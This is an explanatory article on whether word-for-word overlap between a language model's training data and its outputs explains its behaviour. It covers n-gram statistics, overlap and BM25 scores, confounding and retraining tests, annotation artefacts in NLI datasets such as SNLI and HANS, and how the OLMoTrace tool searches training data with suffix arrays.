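# Lexical overlap between training data and model outputs as an explanation of model behaviour

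## N-grams, overlap and what would count as an explanation

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. It learns those probabilities from a training corpus, a body of text that contains trillions of words for large current systems. When a model produces something biased, surprising or suspiciously familiar, researchers often search the corpus for the same wording and offer what they find as an explanation. Such a search measures lexical overlap, which is the words or sequences of words that two texts share, regardless of their meaning.

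Counting the words that training data and model outputs share takes little compute and doesn't require access to the inside of the model, and anyone can check a match by reading it. It is harder to settle how much a match explains, because that depends on how the researcher counted the overlap and what they claim based on it.

### Counting n-grams

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens, or of n consecutive words in work that doesn't use a tokeniser. A bigram has two tokens and a trigram has three. Sliding a window n tokens wide along a text, one token at a time, gives all its n-grams. A text of L tokens contains L − n + 1 of them, so a nine-token sentence has eight bigrams and seven trigrams.

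Counts become predictions through a single ratio. The probability of a token given its context is the probability of the context followed by that token, divided by the probability of the context alone. Both can be estimated from a corpus by dividing a count by the number of positions in the corpus. That number is practically the same above and below the line, so it cancels:

P(token | context) = count(context + token) / count(context)

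Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, estimate bigram probabilities from a corpus of three sentences, "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times. "Am" follows it twice and "do" once, so P(am | I) = 2/3 and P(do | I) = 1/3. "Am" occurs twice, once before "Sam" and once at the end of a sentence, so P(Sam | am) = 1/2. The other half goes to an end-of-sentence marker, which counts as a token. With this marker, every occurrence of a word has exactly one successor, so the probabilities of what follows each word add up to 1.

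A longer context ought to give a better prediction, because it narrows down what can follow. After "Sam I" this corpus has only "am", with probability 1. But that estimate comes from a single sentence, and the problem of having too few examples grows quickly with n. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, with a vocabulary of 29,066. Jurafsky and Martin calculate that about 844 million bigrams and 7 × 10¹⁷ 4-grams are possible with that vocabulary, and the works contain fewer than 900,000 of either. Only six continuations of "It cannot be" occur in Shakespeare, including a full stop.

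The usual remedy is backoff, which drops the oldest token of the context and counts again when the corpus has no example of a long sequence. For example, the corpus does not contain "Sam I do", so ordinary backoff estimates the probability of "do" after "Sam I" from the context "I" alone, which gives 1/3. A common shortcut multiplies the result by 0.4 for each token dropped, which gives about 0.13, but the scores then no longer add up to 1. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) shortens the context only when the context itself is missing from the corpus. "Sam I" is in the corpus, so this rule gives "do" a probability of zero. The three rules give different answers from the same corpus, so a claim that "the counts predict" something is incomplete unless it specifies the rule.

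A larger corpus helps less than one might expect. Liu and colleagues applied their rule to 360 billion tokens, using a suffix array (a sorted index of every position in the corpus) instead of a table of counts. They tested it on human-written documents, after removing text that overlapped heavily with those documents from the corpus. At the median position, the longest run of preceding text that also occurred in the corpus was six tokens.

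### Four measures of overlap

Suppose that a model writes "at the end of the day the glacier melts", and that the corpus contains two nine-word documents:

- Document A: "at the end of the day we went home"
- Document B: "when a glacier melts the sea rises a little"

A reader would say that B is about the same thing as the output, while A only shares a cliché with it. Only some scores reflect this difference.

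The simplest measure of overlap is the fraction of n-grams in the output that also occur in the document. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, use its complement, the fraction that occur nowhere in the training corpus, and call it n-novelty. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct n-grams that both texts contain by the number that at least one of them contains. Teaching slides from Princeton University call the first measure "containment" and Jaccard similarity "resemblance". Containment can change when the two texts are swapped, but resemblance stays the same. The longest shared span is the length of the longest stretch of output that occurs word for word in the document.

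BM25 comes from search engines. It ranks documents by the words they share with a query, here the model's output, and gives rare words more weight. *Latent Terms* (2026), a paper on search methods, describes it as still surprisingly competitive with modern neural methods. In the version that Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, use, the score of document D for query Q is a sum over the words t of the query:

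BM25(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, D) / [ f(t, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length(D) / average length) ]

IDF(t) = ln( 1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5) )

Here f(t, D) is the number of times t occurs in D, N is the number of documents in the collection, and n(t) is the number that contain t. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is large for rare words and close to zero for words that appear in nearly every document. The constant k₁ controls how quickly repetition stops adding to the score, and b controls how heavily the formula penalises long documents. Some versions multiply the fraction by k₁ + 1, which changes every score by the same factor and does not affect the ranking.

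In this example, the collection holds 1,000 documents with an average length of nine words. "At", "the", "end", "of" and "day" each occur in 800 documents, while "glacier" and "melts" each occur in five. The value of k₁ is 1.2. Documents A and B are both of average length, so the length correction is 1 and b has no effect. Each common word has an IDF of 0.22, and each rare word has an IDF of 5.20. "Glacier" therefore adds 5.20 × 1/2.2, or 2.37, to B's score, while "at" adds only 0.10 to A's.

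| Measure | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the output's words found | 7/9 | 5/9 |
| Share of its bigrams found | 5/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of its trigrams found | 4/7 | 0/7 |
| Jaccard similarity of bigrams | 5/11 = 0.45 | 1/15 = 0.07 |
| Longest shared span | 6 words | 2 words |
| BM25 | 0.83 | 5.04 |

Document A ranks first on every measure except BM25, on which B scores about six times as high. The longest span is suited to questions about copying, while BM25 is suited to questions about subject matter. BM25 ignores word order, so B would still score 5.04 if its words were shuffled.

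Document length can also make the other measures disagree. Suppose A is part of an article with 1,000 distinct bigrams, and only the same five also appear in the output. The share of the output's bigrams found is still 5/8 and the longest span is still six words, but the Jaccard score falls to 5/1,003, or about 0.005. Jaccard is therefore poor at finding a borrowed sentence in a book, though it works well for detecting that two web pages are copies of each other.

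### Tokens, capitals and the choice of n

Small preprocessing choices also change these numbers. If the output opens with a capital "At" and the search is case-sensitive, the share of bigrams found in A drops from 5/8 to 4/8 and the longest span from six words to five. If the tokeniser splits "glacier" into "glac" and "ier", the longest span shared with B grows from two tokens to three, though neither text has changed. Splitting can also create matches between different words, such as "melts" and "melted", which share a token if the tokeniser cuts both after "melt". Liu and colleagues had to build a second index of the same corpus for models with a different tokeniser.

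Merrill and colleagues give a small example with single letters as tokens, in which the corpus is "hello" and "world" and the text to score is "lloyd". Four of the text's five letters occur in the corpus, as do two of its four letter pairs, one of its three triples and none of its 4-grams. If the tokens were whole words, there would be no overlap. Apart from small effects at the edges of a text, the share of its n-grams found in the corpus does not rise as n grows, so almost any text looks copied at n = 1 and original at n = 50.

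A raw share therefore means little without a baseline, which is usually the share for comparable text that people wrote. Even with a baseline, whether a model's text looks more or less novel than human text can depend on n. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) compared small models with human-written test documents. For models trained on a corpus of Wikipedia articles, 2% to 3% of generated bigrams were new, against 6% in the human text, but for n above 6 the models' text was more novel. Merrill and colleagues found the reverse pattern in Pythia-12B, a larger model trained on the Pile, a public corpus of 334 billion tokens. In its output, 8% of bigrams were new, against 5% in human text, while 93% of 10-grams were new, against 98% in human text. They suggest that the scale of the model and its training data is one reason for the difference.

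The result also depends on how a researcher generates text from the model. The 93% comes from ordinary sampling, in which the program picks each token at random according to its probability. When Merrill and colleagues made the same model always choose its most probable token, and compared the output with the same corpus, the figure fell to 69%.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

Reports of overlap tend to slide between three claims that need different evidence.

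A search establishes that the output and the corpus share wording, provided that the researcher states the tokenisation, the treatment of capitals and the value of n. This finding describes the two texts and would be just as true if a person had written the output. Showing that they share an unusual amount of wording also requires a baseline.

*Corpus counts predict the output.* This claim requires a rule, fixed in advance, that turns counts into a prediction, and a test on outputs not used to choose the rule. The rule should also beat a simpler one, such as always guessing the most common token. A successful prediction is stronger evidence than a match found afterwards, because it could have failed, but it does not show that the corpus caused the output. The counts of Liu and colleagues gave the actual next token a probability above one half for 47% of the tokens in human-written documents.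 The people who wrote those documents had not learned English from that corpus. The counts could predict their phrasing because it has common origins with the phrasing in the corpus.

The claim that *the text caused the output* requires evidence about what would have happened without the text. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with the incomplete sentence "Barack Obama was born in ...". A model might pick a place because it memorised the full sentence, because the place often follows "was born in", or because the place often appears near Obama's name. When all three apply to the same place, a match between the counts and the answer doesn't show which one explains the model's choice.

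Lexical overlap is hard to use as an explanation because of confounding, where something else produces both the match and the output. Stock phrases are the clearest example. Merrill and colleagues found that Pythia-12B had generated a 64-token passage from the Apache software licence, which occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile, so the match doesn't identify any one document as the source. Topic is a less obvious confounder. Nearly any competent model will use glacier vocabulary to answer a question about glaciers, so its answer will overlap with every document on glaciers, including those it wasn't trained on.

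Duplicated text distorts the baseline of human writing against which a model is compared. *Near-duplicates and shingling* cites some estimates that as many as 40% of web pages are duplicates of other pages. Merrill and colleagues ran into this problem when they first used the Pile's validation documents, which its makers had set aside from training, as their sample of human writing. A quarter of those documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data. The model looked more original than this baseline at every n, so they switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the Pile's collection date.

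Statistical adjustment can remove some confounding without any new training. Elazar and colleagues drew a diagram of which quantities they took to affect which others, and used it to decide what to hold constant. Write X for the statistic under test, Y for the model's answer and Z for the confounder:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The left side is the probability of the answer if someone *set* the statistic to a given value, rather than just observed it. The right side compares cases with the same value of the confounder, then averages over its values according to how common each is. With this method they found significant effects of such shallow co-occurrence patterns in the 32 models they examined. The estimate depends on the diagram being correct, and they drew the diagram themselves, so a common cause they overlooked would bias the result.

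### Data influence and the retraining test

Data influence is how much a model's behaviour would change if someone removed a training text or gave it a different weight. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write it as a difference:

influence(z) = m(model trained on D) − m(model trained on D without z)

D is the training data, z is the text in question, and m is any measurement of the model, such as the probability it assigns to a particular sentence. Because the definition does not involve wording, a document can have a large influence on an output without sharing a phrase with it, and a perfect match can have zero influence. Anders and colleagues therefore use "similarity" only for scores computed from the texts alone and "influence" only for this comparison between models.

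A retraining test compares a model's behaviour with and without particular text in its training data. The researcher deletes text chosen by a fixed rule, such as every document that contains a certain 8-gram, then trains a new model from scratch with everything else unchanged and measures the behaviour again. Deleting an equal amount of unrelated text in a separate run is a useful control, since a smaller corpus might alter the behaviour by itself.

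A null result from removing one document doesn't show that removing a group of similar documents would also have no effect. If one copy of the Apache licence is deleted and 45,000 remain, the model will presumably recite it as before. Each copy has almost no influence on its own, but the copies together may account for the whole behaviour. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that scoring examples one at a time ignores interactions between them, including those between near-duplicates.

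The other complication is chance. Training starts from random values and takes the data in random batches, so two runs on identical data give different models. Comparing one model trained with the text to one trained without it therefore cannot show whether the text or chance caused a difference between them. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose comparing whole distributions of outcomes over many runs. Comparing averages may not be enough, because they found in a small curve-fitting task that removing one data point hardly changed the average prediction but made the results vary much more from run to run.

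Measuring a training example's influence properly means retraining the model without it, which takes a lot of compute. *LoRIF* (2026) tested the removal of just 50 examples from the training data of GPT2-small, a tiny language model by present standards. This took 2,550 training runs: for each of 50 random starting points, one model was trained on the full data and 50 were trained with a single example missing. No one can do that for every document in a corpus of trillions of tokens, so most work on influence estimates it from the model's gradients instead of retraining.

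## Words in training data that give away the label

Retraining is practical when the model is small and the training data is a labelled dataset rather than a large part of the web, as was the case in research on natural language inference around 2018. In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. "Entailment" means the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, "contradiction" means it can't be true, and "neutral" means it might be.

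The two largest datasets were SNLI, with about 550,000 pairs based on photo captions, and MNLI, which covers several genres. For both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis to fit each label, so their choice of words came to depend on the label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) calls the resulting patterns annotation artefacts. A model can use such a pattern as a shortcut to get the right answer without the skill that the dataset is supposed to test.

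### Counting which words go with which label

Gururangan and colleagues looked for these patterns with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ P(word, label) / (P(word) × P(label)) ] = log [ P(label | word) / P(label) ]

The second form is easier to use because P(label | word) is the share of the word's occurrences that carry the label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) lists such shares for SNLI. Among the hypotheses counted, "nobody" occurs 52 times, always in a contradiction. About a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, so the PMI is log(1.00 / 0.33), or 1.10 with natural logarithms.

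A word that occurs only once also gets the maximum score, because its single occurrence can have only one label. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every word-label count before calculating PMI. For "nobody", this changes 52 out of 52 to 152 out of 352 and lowers the score to 0.26. The table shows the scores with and without the added 100 for four of the words that Poliak and colleagues list.

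| Word | Label | Occurrences | Share with the label | PMI | PMI after adding 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opposing | entailment | 5 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.03 |
| nobody | contradiction | 52 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.26 |
| no | contradiction | 31 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| sleeping | contradiction | 108 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.36 |

"Opposing" drops from joint first to last, and "sleeping" overtakes "nobody". In a full training set, common words have much larger counts, so adding 100 affects them less.

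Negation is probably linked to contradiction because negating a sentence is the quickest way to contradict it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives the example of a worker who reads "A boy in a large pool" and writes "Nobody is in a pool". "Sleeping" works similarly, because a sleeping person isn't doing whatever the caption describes. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that "cat" became a sign of contradiction because so many photos showed dogs.

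The instructions probably contributed too. They illustrated the task with two dogs running through a field, and their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI. The sample contradiction, about pets sitting on a couch, contained no negation, so the instructions don't explain why "nobody" is associated with contradiction.

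### Classifiers that received only the hypothesis

If the hypothesis gives away the label, a classifier should be able to predict the label without seeing the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that represents a text by its words and bigrams, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%. On MNLI, it scored 53.9% on test items from the same genres as the training data (against 35.4% for the most common label) and 52.3% on items from other genres (against 35.2%).

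Poliak and colleagues also tested a neural network without the premise, on ten datasets. It reached 69.0% on SNLI and beat the majority baseline on six of the ten, but the cues were not always of the same kind. In one dataset, a program had made false hypotheses by replacing a word with a bad paraphrase, so the label was given away by bad grammar, as in "That is the road the system works". In another, the network correctly labelled "Experts were sentient" as true and "The campaign was sentient" as false, which takes some information about what the words mean. A high score without the premise therefore shows that the premise is often unnecessary, but finding out why requires looking at the examples.

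It also doesn't show whether a model that receives *both* sentences relies on the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into "easy" items, which fastText got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models depend heavily on artefacts. The drop fits that conclusion, but 72.7% is still far above chance, so the model must also have used the premise.

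*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) replaces the premises with uninformative ones, so any remaining difference in accuracy between easy and hard items has to come from the hypotheses. RoBERTa, a widely used language model from 2019, scored 23.3 percentage points lower on the hard items than on the easy ones, and its accuracy on the hard items was below chance.

Dataset builders now use the hypothesis-only test as a check. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, removing the premise lowered the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases and false alarms) from 87.2 to 23.6, below the 33.3 expected from guessing. The check is weaker if the model hasn't trained on the dataset, because it couldn't have learned the dataset's own cues.

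### HANS: the same words with a different meaning

Gururangan and colleagues also found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI contained only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Workers had apparently written many entailments by deleting words from the premise. A model could learn from this to label a hypothesis as entailed whenever all its words appear in the premise.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test set called HANS to find out whether models judge entailment by shared words. In one example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. The two premises contain the same words, so a method that only checks for shared words has to give both pairs the same label.

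HANS has 30,000 items from 30 sentence templates, and it covers three versions of the shortcut:

- **Lexical overlap:** the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, as in the example above.
- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains "the artist slept".

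In half of the items the hypothesis does follow. McCoy and colleagues tested four models after training them on MNLI, including BERT, then one of the best language models available. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, where guessing gives 50%, it almost always answered "entailment":

| Type of item | BERT's accuracy when the hypothesis follows | BERT's accuracy when it does not |
|---|---|---|
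| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

BERT got every item wrong in which the subject and object had swapped places. Crowd workers also found some of the sentences hard, averaging 76%. But they did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%), so their mistakes don't seem to come from the same shortcut.

The overlap in HANS is between two parts of the input. Neither sentence has to occur in the training data, but the association between overlap and a label comes from there. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training examples in MNLI that supported the lexical overlap shortcut and 261 that contradicted it. A pair with full overlap was therefore an entailment 89% of the time, which gives a PMI of about 0.98, close to the unsmoothed score for "sleeping".

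Counting single words would miss lexical overlap, because it depends on how the two sentences relate. *UNMASK* (2026) showed this limit when it compared automatic ways of finding shortcuts. With ordinary training, BERT averaged 9.5% on the lexical overlap items where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. Training that discounted shortcuts found by PMI raised the average to 40.1%. When the search also covered combinations of features from both sentences, the average was 54.3%, though results varied a lot between runs.

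McCoy and colleagues also changed the training data. They added 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates, about 8% of the size of MNLI, and trained the models again. BERT then scored 100% on all six types of item, and its accuracy on MNLI barely changed (84.4% against 84.1%). The architecture was the same, so BERT had already been capable of learning the task, but MNLI had provided too little training signal for it. This experiment reverses the retraining test by adding text instead of removing it. It shows that the mix of training examples can control the behaviour, but not that the 2,158 supporting examples had caused it. Those examples make up under 1% of MNLI, and the many pairs with partial overlap may have mattered more.

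The added examples could also teach a new shortcut. In one run, McCoy and colleagues left out passive premises whose hypotheses follow from them, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" with the hypothesis "The tourists supported the authors", but kept passive premises whose hypotheses do not follow. BERT's accuracy on the omitted type fell from 100% to 0%, probably because it had learned to reject any hypothesis with a passive premise.

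### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

"Nobody" looks like an obvious artefact, but it's harder to say in general which correlations are legitimate. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that no correlation between a single word and a label is legitimate. For example, most film reviews that contain "amazing" are positive, but the word also occurs in sarcasm and after "not", so a competent reader judges the whole sentence. They argue that a test of language understanding should therefore make every label equally likely given any single word. Otherwise, a model can score well by using facts about how people chose their words.

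They also show why real datasets fail this standard. Suppose that "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative texts, but a writer who thinks of a negative text with "amazing" in it discards it with probability r and starts again. For every positive text that survives, 1 − r negative ones do, so the share of positive texts becomes:

P(positive | amazing) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.2, the share is 56%. Collecting more data in the same way leaves it at 56% and only makes the bias easier to detect.

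Gardner and colleagues measure that bias with a z-score, which takes into account how often a word occurs:

z = (p − p₀) / √( p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n )

Here p is the share of the word's occurrences with a given label, p₀ is the share expected by chance (1/3 for SNLI), and n is the number of occurrences. A word with a share of 36% has a z-score of 0.6 if it occurs 100 times, but 5.7 if it occurs 10,000 times. The second score passes the strict threshold, which is about 5 for a vocabulary of 28,000 words. PMI without smoothing is 0.08 in both cases and would rank the word far below "nobody". The z-score picked out ordinary words such as "for" and "to", which lean towards neutral, and "there" and "near", which lean towards entailment.

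Gardner and colleagues tested whether models had learned these weaker biases by giving a model trained on SNLI a single word as its entire input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores to the 50 with the lowest. The high-scoring words raised the probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and that the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

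Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this definition treats very different correlations as the same. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually doesn't change the label, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. "Amazing" contributes to the meaning that determines the label, while "pizza" predicts the label only because these reviewers like pizza, and that correlation would disappear among reviewers who don't.

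Eisenstein also shows that it is unlikely for every word to be uninformative. Suppose each review contains only a verb, which may be negated, and an adjective. If 90% of both positive and negative reviews avoid negation, then 90% of the positive ones use a positive adjective ("is great"), but only 10% of the negative ones do ("isn't great"). "Great" is then a strong cue for the positive label, even though nobody introduced a bias. For both the verb and the adjective to be uninformative, people would have to write "isn't disappointing" as often as "is great".

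Even "nobody" is relevant by Eisenstein's standard, because changing "A boy is in a pool" to "Nobody is in a pool" changes what follows from the sentence. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) therefore puts negation in a separate class, since the label depends on it but can't be determined from it alone.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different goals. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful to a program that only has to sort real reviews, but object to it in a test of understanding. Eisenstein is more concerned with which correlations will fail on new data, and argues that no statistic can identify them without knowledge of the task.

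A count over the training data can suggest a shortcut, but finding out whether a model uses it requires changing the input. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two ways to do this. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the label, such as the food in a review, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes a small change that should reverse the label, such as swapping "actor" and "judge" in the premise from McCoy and colleagues, and checks that the prediction reverses too.

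### Lexical influence in current models

These experiments mostly used small classifiers trained on a single labelled dataset, so their scores are weak evidence about today's models. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) applied a related test to newer models in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each before and after instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), and two embedding models, built on Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Embedding models turn texts into lists of numbers, called vectors, so that a search engine can compare the texts' meanings.

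Each test item is a triplet. One has the anchor "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase "The building contains the parked motorcycle" and the distractor "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building". The distractor shares seven of the anchor's eight words but means something else, while the paraphrase shares only three. Rizwan and colleagues took a vector for each sentence from every layer of the model, either by averaging the vectors of its tokens or by using the last one. They then measured the distances between the sentences. The model succeeds on a triplet if:

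distance(anchor, paraphrase) < min[ distance(anchor, distractor), distance(paraphrase, distractor) ]

The success rate is the share of triplets that meet this condition. If the distances were in random order, the rate would be one in three.

The embedding models succeeded almost every time on CounterFact, a dataset in which the distractor usually names a different person or place. They did much worse on SugarCrepe++, the source of the motorcycle example. On that dataset, they performed best when the distractor changed the main object, and performed poorly when it changed only a property, such as a colour, or a relation, such as "inside".

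Instruction tuning made little difference in the first half of the network. In later layers, success rates rose faster in the tuned models than in the originals, but failures on SugarCrepe++ remained common even near the final layer. Rizwan and colleagues infer that the models become sensitive to wording in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next token, and that later training only partly corrects this. Their explanation remains a hypothesis because they didn't examine the pretraining data or retrain a model with any of it removed.

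The distance between two sentences' vectors also doesn't show how a model would answer a question about them. A model might place the two motorcycle sentences close together and still say correctly which one is indoors. Two further experiments looked at practical consequences. In the first, a language model wrote texts that reused the words of a news article but were about something else. BERTScore, an automatic measure of summary quality, rated these texts at least as highly as the real summary for 64% of 500 articles, and BARTScore, a similar measure, did so for 20%. Both measures run on older models, so this result applies more to common evaluation tools than to current chatbots.

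In the second experiment, Rizwan and colleagues edited the weights of Llama 3 8B to change individual facts, then asked it about unrelated facts that should have stayed the same. The model's most probable next token changed in 56.6% of cases when the question's wording resembled the edited sentence, and in 49.3% when they asked for the same facts in different words. Shared wording therefore made these unintended changes somewhat more common, but most of the effect remained when there was little overlap.

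## Matching a chatbot's answer to its training data: OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), highlights passages in a chatbot's answer that occur word for word in its training data and shows some of the documents that contain them. A program can read through a dataset like SNLI in seconds, but a chatbot's training data runs to trillions of tokens, which would take far too long to read for every answer, so OLMoTrace searches an index instead. This requires access to the full training data, which most companies do not publish. Ai2 publishes it for its OLMo models.

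### The suffix array

The index is a suffix array. Take a corpus of six words, "the cat saw the cat sleep". A suffix is everything from one position to the end of the corpus, so this corpus has six of them. In alphabetical order, they are:

| Row | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | cat saw the cat sleep |
| 2 | 5 | cat sleep |
| 3 | 3 | saw the cat sleep |
| 4 | 6 | sleep |
| 5 | 1 | the cat saw the cat sleep |
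| 6 | 4 | the cat sleep |

The suffix array is the middle column: 2, 5, 3, 6, 1, 4. It doesn't store the suffixes themselves, because a program can read them from the corpus once it knows where they start.

Sorting puts all suffixes that begin with the same phrase next to each other. To find "the cat", a program can start near the middle, as a person would with a dictionary. Row 4 is "sleep", which comes before "the cat" alphabetically, so the program can ignore rows 1 to 4. Both remaining rows begin with "the cat", so the phrase occurs twice, at positions 1 and 4. These rows also give the next-word probabilities. One of the two continues with "saw", so P(saw | the cat) = 1/2.

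This method is called binary search. Each comparison halves the number of remaining rows, so doubling the corpus adds only one comparison. Searching a trillion tokens takes about 40 comparisons.

Liu and colleagues used this idea to build infini-gram, the search engine behind the next-token counts described earlier. It stores each token as a two-byte number and each position as a five-byte number, for a total of seven bytes per token. The index for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes up about 10 terabytes, and a single machine with 128 processor cores built it in about two days. A table of all 5-gram counts for the same corpus would take up 28 terabytes and could not be used to count longer phrases.

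The index stays on disk, split into parts called shards that the program searches in parallel. Counts from separate indexes can be added together, so Liu and colleagues could combine four corpora with a total of 5 trillion tokens. On the 1.4-trillion-token corpus, counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is.

### One search for each starting position

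*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) extends infini-gram from single phrases to whole answers. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, it indexes 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, nearly all of them from pretraining data. The post-training data, which teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, has 1.6 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the total.

OLMoTrace begins by finding the *maximal matching spans* in an answer. These are passages that also occur in the training data and aren't part of a longer match. A span must contain only whole words and can't continue past the end of a sentence or line. Liu, Blanton and colleagues tested the tool on answers that averaged 458 tokens. A text of that length contains about 105,000 possible spans, but the tool needs only one search for each of the 458 starting positions.

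Suppose a model has written "the cat sat down" and its training data is the six-word corpus above. A search for the whole phrase finds no match, but it ends where the phrase would belong in the sorted list, between row 4 ("sleep") and row 5 ("the cat saw the cat sleep"). The phrase shares no opening words with row 4 and two with row 5, so the longest match starting from its first word is "the cat".

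The program doesn't have to check any other rows. All rows that begin with "the cat" form a block, and alphabetical order places "the cat sat down" either inside that block or at its edge. The same is true of longer openings, so if any row began with "the cat sat", one of the two neighbours would too.

Searching from the second word finds the match "cat", and searching from "sat" or "down" finds nothing. The program drops "cat" because it is already part of "the cat". In general, it goes through the matches from left to right and keeps one only if it ends later than all those before it.

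The searches are independent, so they can run in parallel, and disk speed limits how fast they finish. Each search makes about 40 comparisons in each of 12 shards, with two disk reads per comparison, for a total of 960 reads per token. At 80,000 reads per second, an answer of 458 tokens should take about 5.5 seconds. On 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use, finding the spans and retrieving their documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

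### From matches to highlights

Nearly every part of an answer matches something in the training data, because short runs of common words occur everywhere. OLMoTrace therefore keeps only the spans with the lowest *span unigram probability*, which is the product of the frequencies of a span's tokens in the training data. The number of spans it keeps is 5% of the answer's token count, rounded up, which is 23 for an answer of 458 tokens.

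For example, suppose that each common word makes up 1% of the training data and each rare word one millionth. Six common words, such as "at the end of the day", have a probability of (10⁻²)⁶, or 10⁻¹². Three rare words, such as "subglacial meltwater channels", have a probability of (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁸, so the filter ranks them higher even though the phrase is shorter. Ten common words would have a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and rank above both.

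Liu, Blanton and colleagues first ranked the spans by length alone, which led to less relevant documents. But the product of word probabilities treats words as if they occurred independently, so it can't distinguish an unusual combination from a stock phrase. A long sentence from a software licence gets a tiny value even if the training data contains it tens of thousands of times.

For each remaining span, the tool retrieves up to ten documents. Most spans occur no more than ten times, and for the others the tool picks ten documents at random. A user who traces the Apache licence will therefore see only a few of its many copies.

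The next step merges overlapping spans into one highlight, and snippets from the same document into one entry. This makes the display tidier, but a highlight isn't always a verbatim match. If one document contains "the old stone bridge" and another contains "stone bridge over the river", then "the old stone bridge over the river" can appear as one highlight even though neither document contains all of it. In *Going beyond open data*, the post that announced the tool, Liu (2025) tells users to expect such cases.

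Finally, OLMoTrace ranks the retrieved documents with BM25, using the user's question and the model's answer together as the query, and colours them by relevance. BM25 gives rarer words more weight, but rarity is measured only within the retrieved documents. If most of them mention glaciers, the word "glacier" will hardly affect the ranking. BM25 also can't add a document that explains the same subject in different words, because OLMoTrace only retrieves documents that share a distinctive span with the answer.

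To test the ranking, an expert scored the relevance of the top five documents for each of the 98 conversations from 0 to 3. For a question about breast cancer symptoms, a document on heart attack symptoms would score 0, one on cancer in general 1, one on a side effect of breast cancer treatment 2, and one on a specific symptom of breast cancer 3. The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43, but the expert was scoring an early version of the tool.

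Liu, Blanton and colleagues then switched to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as the judge. It was somewhat stricter, giving the same early version 1.73 for the first document and 1.28 for the top five. They used its scores to adjust the settings, and the final version scored 1.82 and 1.50. These figures may be slightly too favourable, since the same judge guided the tuning. Of the top five documents, 45% still scored below 2, meaning they were off the subject, too general or not informative enough. The scores measure only whether a document is about the right subject, not whether it influenced the answer.

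The method seems to find the original reliably when a text is a copy. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) rebuilt OLMoTrace from its published description and tested it on 192 passages copied from three corpora. The rebuilt version retrieved the source document every time.

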